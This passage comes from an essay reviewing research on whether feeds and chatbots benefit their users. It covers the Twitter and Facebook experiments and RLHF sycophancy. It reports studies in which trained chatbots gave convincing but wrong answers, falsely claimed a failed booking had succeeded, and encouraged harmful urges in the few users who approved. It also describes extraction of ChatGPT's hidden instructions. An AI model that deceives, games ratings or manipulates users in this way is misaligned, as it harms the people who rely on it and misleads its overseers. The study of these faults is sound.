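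Tempting posts can also be good ones. If raising *p* also makes each post more valuable, so that *v* equals 2 + *p*, the user's benefit rises until visits last about 12 posts, and falls to zero by the time they last about 30. The operator can't tell from the length of visits alone where the benefit starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the operator wants to make users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not greed. They also assume that users correctly predict the overall benefit of a visit, so nobody visits a feed that makes them worse off on average. Without that assumption, a visit can do much more harm. A user who thinks *p* is 0.9 expects a small benefit and opens the app. If *p* is really 0.95, she will on average view 19 posts after she has had enough and end up 9 units worse off.

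The model also treats a user's considered preferences as the real ones. That seems right for someone who wanted to be asleep by eleven, but less clearly right for someone who thinks he should watch documentaries and is later glad he watched a comedian instead.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

If feeds exploit impulse, people should want something different when they stop to think about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each participant, and covered the page so the participant could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

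Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions its writer expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to their political opponents and how it affected their opinion of those opponents.

The comparison with followed accounts is important, since a feed might be full of angry tweets only because the user chose to follow angry people. The figures in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the engagement ranking scored higher than the chronological feed.

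| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (both by 0.24 standard deviations). Participants thought somewhat worse of their opponents after reading the tweets it selected. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' content.

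Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a user could spend longer on a feed even though she liked its political tweets less.

The ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because contented users are more likely to return. Someone who remembers laughing at one tweet and being furious about another may find it hard to say whether the ten together were worth reading.

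Milli and colleagues then built a feed from what participants said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, and made readers happier.

But it achieved this mainly by removing tweets from people on the other side of politics. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A user who got the feed she had asked for might think that political debate had become kinder, when she was mostly seeing fewer attacks on people like herself. She might not realise that she was also seeing less of what the other side had to say.

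Other researchers had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately and not only on impulse. If so, asking users to think harder about their choices won't make their political reading more balanced.

The operator may be able to avoid the drawback. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, whereas Twitter could have searched a far larger pool for polite tweets from opponents.

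The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study captured only a moment in their use of the site, and their ratings were on-the-spot judgements, not measures of benefit. To measure benefit, researchers have to see how people's lives change when their feed changes.

### Paying people to leave

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow have run two large experiments of this kind. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier one, in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and they reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and valued it less than before.

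The lower value suggests that people had overestimated how much Facebook was worth to them, but they may also have lost the habit of using it. Suppose a user asks for $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and after a month without it asks for only $80. She may have learned that she needs Facebook less than she thought. Or she may have lost the habit, in which case Facebook was worth $100 to her then and is worth $80 now.

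Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people before the break what price they expect to name after it. If the user correctly predicts $80, she understands her habit and has made no mistake. If she predicts $100, she didn't foresee how the break would change her opinion.

The second experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), was about the 2020 presidential election and covered Instagram as well as Facebook. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. Before and after, participants said how often in the past four weeks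 they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of 52.4% of it. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the change was equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

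These effects are small, though not trivial for something so simple. The average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect. But an individual could hardly have noticed a change this small, particularly in the autumn of 2020.

People in the comparison group felt worse around the election, by about 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook offset more than half of that decline, but not all. A typical participant who left in September would therefore have felt slightly worse in early November than before, and could easily have concluded that leaving hadn't helped. To see that it had, she would have needed to know how she would have felt if she had stayed.

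Researchers also have difficulty telling whether a feed is good for its users without an experiment. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A user who compares her mood in weeks of heavy and light use is using a similar method with far less data. She may also have used the app more because she was already unhappy.

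The effects may be larger for some groups than the averages. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Leaving did not help heavy users significantly more than light users, so the hours someone spends on an app may be a poor guide to whether it makes them unhappy.

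Participants who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. So the Instagram experiment mainly compared Instagram with other apps and websites, and spending the time away from a screen could have a different benefit.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and everyone who took part had agreed to leave the platforms for $25 a week. People who would refuse that offer may benefit more from the platforms. Participants also left while their friends stayed, so the experiment could not test whether people who stay because others do would all be better off leaving together.

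A slight improvement in mood after quitting Facebook also doesn't prove that people were wrong to use it. Someone may accept being a little more anxious in order to hear about a cousin's wedding or find customers for a shop. If she knows that Facebook worsens her mood and still thinks it worthwhile, she has judged correctly.

### How well people foresee their own use

Self-control offers a clearer test, because people can make predictions that researchers can check. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with two interventions. One temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them limit their own future screen time. A later policy brief by the same team, also titled *Digital addiction*, puts the sample at roughly 2,000 American adults, studied in 2020.

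The payments still affected people's use after they ended, which suggests that social media use is a habit. If people had been responding only to the money, their use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped. The limits also reduced use substantially. Someone who always uses an app exactly as much as she wants has no reason to restrict her use tomorrow, so the demand for limits is evidence that people expect to give in to temptation.

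The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people paid too little attention to how their current use would make the habit stronger later, and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

Spending more time on social media than one wants and underestimating that time are separate mistakes. Suppose a user would like to spend 60 minutes a day on social media, expects to spend 70 and actually spends 87. The 27 minutes above what she wants are 31% of her use, and she foresees 10 of them but not the other 17. She might have set a strict limit if she had foreseen all 27, but she would have seen no need for one if she had expected to spend exactly 60 minutes.

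Tools that users must switch on themselves will reach too few people, because those who most underestimate their problem see the least reason to look for help. The model of impulsive and considered preferences also leaves out these people, who can keep opening an app that makes them worse off because they wrongly expect to stop in time.

The 31% is an estimate from a model, so it depends on how well the model describes people's choices. It also comes from 2020, when the pandemic had changed many people's daily routines. Participants seemed to benefit from cutting down. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, they reported being less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or to use them to procrastinate. But people who have just made an effort to cut down may be inclined to report that it helped.

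### Calling it addiction

Some people probably make the opposite mistake and think they have less control than they do. In 2025 the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported that some users call themselves addicted without having the symptoms of addiction. A person may open an app thirty times a day because she automatically reaches for her phone whenever she waits for a lift. If she can leave the phone at home without distress, and her work and friendships don't suffer, she has a strong habit rather than an addiction.

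This is compatible with the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, because 31% is a share of time spent, not of people. A hundred users could each lose twenty minutes a day to impulse without any of them being addicted. Similarly, a third of the TikTok users in the study of American students gave addiction as a reason for staying, but some may have meant only that they watched more than they intended.

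Whether people call their app use a habit or an addiction affects what they try to do about it. Someone with a habit might move the app off her home screen or turn off notifications. If she thinks she is addicted, she may not bother, because she expects to fail. She would be right that she uses the app too much but would overestimate how hard it is to use it less.

### When recommendations help

So far the evidence has mostly concerned harm, but people use recommender systems because they are useful. Netflix offers about 7,000 films and series in the United States, more than most subscribers would want to read through. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) used viewing records from two million subscribers to estimate how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations differently.

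| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The estimates come from a model in which recommending a title raises the chance that a subscriber will watch it. To check the model, the researchers ran a randomised experiment that showed people more or fewer recommendations of particular kinds. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with their actual switching.

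Subscribers who were recommended a title watched it more often than the average subscriber who was not, and the researchers also examined why. About 51% of the difference arose because those people were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% arose because the recommendation affected them more than it would have affected others, and only 7% came from the effect of showing the title to just anyone. Netflix's software therefore works mainly by finding people who are likely to respond to a title, which counts against the idea that a recommender can make people watch whatever it shows them.

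People can respond to a series because it suits them or because they find it hard to stop watching. The model's bonus covers both, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, even though most of them worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. They do point out that engagement and variety are strongly correlated with long-term satisfaction and with whether people keep subscribing.

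Netflix customers pay a subscription, so they regularly have to decide whether it is still worth the money. This gives the company a reason to care about satisfaction that a free app lacks. Results from Netflix therefore can't show how much people benefit from a free feed of short videos.

Shopping provides somewhat better evidence of benefit, because customers give up money for what they choose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports that Donnelly and colleagues estimated, in a large field experiment, that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists, though some gained much more than others. The experiment concerned Wayfair, an online furniture shop. People usually think longer about buying a sofa than about watching the next video, though they do buy some things on impulse.

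Uğurel and Yabe propose that software should recommend something only if it is likely to leave the person better off than what they would have chosen themselves. By that standard, personalised rankings could be good for people who would otherwise spend an hour looking for a lamp, but bad for people who would otherwise have gone to bed. The same person may be in either situation at different times.

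### Which way people are wrong

The error with the strongest evidence is that people underestimate how much impulse and habit will determine their future use. Many know they have a problem but expect it to be smaller than it turns out to be. There is also fairly good evidence that people ask for more money to give up Facebook before they have tried living without it than afterwards, though they may ask for less afterwards partly because they have lost the habit.

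Both errors make a feed seem better than it is. People who call themselves addicted without having the symptoms make it seem more powerful than it is. Users who believe Facebook has ruined their happiness and users who believe it has greatly improved it are probably both wrong on average, since leaving it for a few weeks changes mood so little. Some may still be right about themselves, but none of these experiments was designed to identify them.

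To test whether users can tell if a feed is good for them, researchers could ask a large group to predict how their mood, sleep and time on the app would change if they left the app, or if the operator ranked posts by next-day ratings instead of engagement. They would then randomly assign people to leave, get the new ranking or keep the ordinary feed, and measure the same outcomes for several months. Phones could record time on the app and wrist sensors could record sleep, so the study would rely less on self-reports.

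The average prediction would show whether users are too optimistic or too pessimistic, but it would be more useful to compare people who had expected to gain from leaving with people who had not. If the first group gained more, users would have some idea of what the app was doing to them, even if they were wrong about the size of the effect. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 35,000 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between the two groups' gains. Roughly that many people took part in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram combined.

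Finding out how a feed affects one person is harder. An operator could switch a volunteer between two rankings at random each week for a year, without telling her which she had. Even then, her average mood under the two rankings could differ by chance by about half of its normal week-to-week variation. The method would also miss effects that take months to build up. But it could identify people whom a ranking affects strongly and quickly, and researchers could check whether those people had already said so.

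## Whether users can tell if a chatbot is good for them

A feed's operator can check viewing time against users' ratings, as in the invented example of the three posts. But developers often train chatbots on such ratings, so the user's judgement is the proxy. A chatbot can then score well either by giving better answers or by making its answers seem better than they are. The ratings rise in both cases, so they cannot show which one happened.

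The best-studied fault of this kind is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

### From a rating to a changed chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to continue text from a very large collection of writing, then trains it to imitate good answers. The next stage uses ratings and, in outline, has four steps.

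1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. Some of them are paid raters and others are ordinary users.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because people could not rate every answer that the training needs.
3. The chatbot answers many new questions, and the reward model scores the answers.
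4. Software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common type of reward model gives each answer a score that fits this formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.2 higher. This preference is too slight to notice in a handful of ratings, but step 4 favours the flattering answer whenever the choice comes up, so the chatbot could end up flattering people much more than 55% of the time.

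Developers can limit this by keeping the chatbot close to its earlier version and by also using other scores. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. As with a feed, the result depends on how much weight the developer gives each score.

### When people approve more wrong answers

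*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer. They also hired ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more when they were right, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

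| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges were wrong about 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. They were not being careless, since the reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

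After training, the reading model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its faulty programs could pass every test the students thought of, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

The judges' verdicts were not used in training. One reward model was trained on the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from a public site where users compare two chatbots. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown people mostly check code with simple tests. The models therefore misled the new judges through weaknesses those judges shared with other people. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model's mistakes misled people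 far less often.

The models were small and are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. People given an hour would also have caught more errors. But many people use chatbots to save time, and may not spend even three minutes checking an answer.

### Harmful advice for the few who welcome it

A chatbot may also treat users differently according to what each will probably approve of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

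In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they were told about the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might have given a thumbs-up before discovering at the airport that they had no ticket.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved of being encouraged to act on the urge. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else good advice. These users were satisfied, and the rest would have had no reason to complain.

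Developers might not have noticed either, because the trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about its bookings, but it began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

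The researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users would respond, as in the earlier simulations of recommenders that shift preferences. They argue, plausibly, that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. But the experiment cannot show that any commercial chatbot has learned to target those users.

### Advice after a quarrel

Experiments with real users have studied a milder fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 chatbot models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer of every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

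The Decoder describes one example from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

The 51% probably overstates the flattery somewhat. The researchers chose only posts on which the forum had found against the writer, so every disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user, even though some individual readers would also have disagreed with the forum. Developers have also released many models since the tests, which ran between March and August 2025 according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

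The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. They had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had used the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had used the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

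The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People still preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, according to the preprint.

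Being wary of AI did not protect participants from flattery. In one of the experiments with written dilemmas, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the wording was the same. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated the advice lower, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

The study had no neutral chatbot, which makes these results harder to interpret. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may have arisen because the critical version made people feel guiltier than they should have. Participants may also have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a fair comparison is hard to design. In the live conversations, the chatbot had only the participant's account, so some participants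 may have been in the right.

The study also measured people's intentions and opinions right after one conversation. Someone might still apologise a week later, or decide after a month of silence from a friend that the advice had been bad.

### One and a half million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The conversations took place in one week of December 2025, and about 60% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are more recent than those from the Reddit tests.

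The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For false beliefs, a case might be mild if the chatbot failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, a case was severe if the user had handed over many decisions in different areas of life to the chatbot.

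Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Even at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These figures are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

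Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk.

The researchers looked for signs within a conversation that the user had already acted on the chatbot's answers. They did not ask the same users to rate the conversations again later. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their values received much less approval than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more than average. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept them.

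One possible reason is that people who send a bad message usually get an angry reply within hours. A man who comes to believe his neighbours are spying on him gets no such correction, and may take every coincidence as further proof. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers used regret as one sign of actions against a user's values, so the low ratings are partly a result of how they chose the cases. The researchers would also have missed anyone who regretted the advice but never told the chatbot.

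The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, particularly from about June, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not tell why. New versions of Claude came out around that time, but users may also have begun to confide in the chatbot more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

They also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of harmful answers. Unlike users, who appeared to like such answers, the reward model did not clearly favour them, but it did not select against them either.

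### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users have noticed flattery at least once, when it suddenly became extreme. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT was soon giving uncritical praise to almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions and destructive plans.

The update changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and how recent its information was, among other things. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

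OpenAI's automated tests found little wrong before the release, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impressions and released the update.

Complaints spread over the weekend. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story, and he called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

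OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and could delay a launch over a model's personality.

Outsiders could not easily check this account of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the reversal and found changes that could explain the flattery. Training and instructions may both have contributed.

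### Why users objected to this flattery and not to the rest

The users in OpenAI's trial had liked the same update that the public complained about a few days later. Praise that is pleasant at first may become tiresome after many answers. The sudden change also let people compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. When users posted their conversations online, others could see that ChatGPT had praised terrible ideas as warmly as their own. If a model became slightly more flattering every month, users would have no such contrast, and somebody who used it alone would not see what it told other people.

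The correction does not seem to have removed milder flattery. Cheng and colleagues took the flattering replies for their written dilemmas from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update by five months. Participants preferred those replies to critical ones. OpenAI may therefore have only returned ChatGPT to a level of flattery that most users did not mind.

A later protest went in the opposite direction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users demanded GPT-4o back, some because they had come to think of it as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. These users may have wanted flattery, but they may also have missed a familiar writing style or a model that suited their work. A company cannot easily tell from such a protest how much of the demand is for warmth and how much is for agreement.

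The two protests are consistent with the experiments. Users can recognise flattery when it is crude and they have something to compare it with, but they tend to mistake it for good advice when it is mild and concerns a question that nobody else will answer for them.

### Whether people learn to discount flattery

Flattery would do less harm if people allowed for it, as they do when a shop assistant says a coat suits them. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and half of them are in the right. The chatbot sides with 90 of the 100 who are right and, as in the Reddit tests, with 51 of the 100 who are wrong. Of the 141 people it sides with, 90 (64%) are right. A user who started out undecided should therefore become only slightly more confident after hearing that he was right. But to work this out, he would need to know how often the chatbot sides with people who are wrong, and he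 cannot learn that from his own conversations.

Cheng and colleagues suggested in their preprint that people may stop preferring flattery once they can see it, perhaps with the help of a warning. A more direct method would be to show users how the chatbot responds when the other person in the quarrel tells their side. If it supports both, its support means very little. Researchers could show the second response to a random half of the participants and see whether they become less sure of themselves and more willing to apologise.

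To find out whether people learn from experience, researchers would need to follow them for longer. They could ask volunteers to write a short essay every week for three months, and give some of them flattering comments from a chatbot and others candid ones. Each volunteer would predict the mark an independent examiner would give the essay, and earn money for accurate predictions. Half of each group would then see the mark.

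At first, users of the flattering chatbot would probably predict marks that were too high. If their predictions became accurate even when they never saw the marks, people can learn to discount flattery on their own. If only those who saw the marks improved, people need outside evidence, which they seldom get about a quarrel or a private suspicion. The researchers should include writers of very different ability, because users who stopped believing all praise would underrate good essays.

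At the end, the volunteers could rate their first month's conversations again. If those who had seen their marks gave the flattering chatbot lower ratings than before, developers could reduce flattery by collecting ratings later, once people know how things turned out. If the ratings stayed high, developers would have to measure the quality of advice without relying on whether users like it.

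## Whether filter bubbles and misinformation weaken accountability

People who think a system is harming them usually have to persuade others before anything changes, and the others may never see the evidence. The activist Eli Pariser warned of this in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). In 2010, while oil from a BP well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got information for investors. Pariser, who is on the left, also found that his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed because he clicked on their links less often than his liberal friends' links.

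A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information that this kind of selection produces. People who buy a partisan newspaper know it is partisan, but Pariser pointed out that people don't choose to enter a filter bubble and can't see what it leaves out.

For filter bubbles to weaken accountability, the software would have to show people a narrower range of information than they would otherwise see. It would have to leave out evidence that someone powerful had done badly, or other people's reasons for thinking so. These omissions would then have to change what people believe and how they vote or protest. A one-sided feed is not enough, since someone who reads only conservative news can still learn from it that a conservative mayor took bribes.

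### How one-sided feeds are

Facebook feeds in the United States lean towards the user's own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used one of the company's models to estimate how far left or right its active adult users were, and scored pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. In the summer of 2020, the typical user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side.

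Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the country, so that would be about 48 million people. Any post from a like-minded source counted, even a holiday photo. Political posts made up 6.9% of the typical user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

People tend to befriend people like themselves, so the software may not be the cause of filter bubbles. Researchers can test this by removing the ranking.

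### Changing feeds during an election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed algorithmic ranking from the feeds of a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, these users saw the newest posts first, which reduced the time they spent on both platforms.

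The chronological feed showed Facebook users a smaller share of content from each political side than the ranked feed did. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what users saw, and sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. With either feed, users saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every post from the other side, so Facebook's ranking did not hide the other side any more than date order did.

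The tone and reliability of the posts changed much more. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They also found no significant differences in how far apart people were on political issues, how much they knew about the election or the news, or whether they took part in politics. Participants had moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube, where other algorithms chose what they saw.

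Over the same three months, Nyhan and colleagues directly changed the balance of sources for about half of 23,377 Facebook users by lowering the ranking of everything from like-minded sources. Participants did not know which feed they had.

| Share of what users saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
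| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Users reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained, and to a smaller share of the posts from the other side. Making feeds less one-sided had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, covering affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and what they believed about misconduct in the election. The researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Many Americans wrongly believed at the time that Donald Trump had won, so those three months were a good time to test whether less one-sided feeds help people agree on facts.

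But Nyhan and colleagues give several reasons not to read too much into this. Facebook supplies only a fraction of the political information people get, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might not have an equal and opposite effect. Many participants had also used Facebook for years, and changing their feeds for three months could not show how those years had affected them.

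### Emergency measures at Facebook

Meta changed the ordinary feed while the researchers were using it for comparison. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

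A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would still have contained fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, but the difference might have been about half as large. By Guess and colleagues' figures, the ranked feed contained about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures reduced that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. However, the two research teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the measures were in force for only part of the experiment. A surge of election rumours might also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

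The objection also affects the results on attitudes. The researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked feed. If Facebook's normal ranking made people more hostile, replacing it might have had a benefit that the experiment missed. The same applies to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which ran on the same platform in the same months.

According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024), the authors stood by their results and pointed out that they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their original article had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Outsiders can't settle the argument because they still don't know exactly when most of the 63 measures applied or what each one did.

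### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

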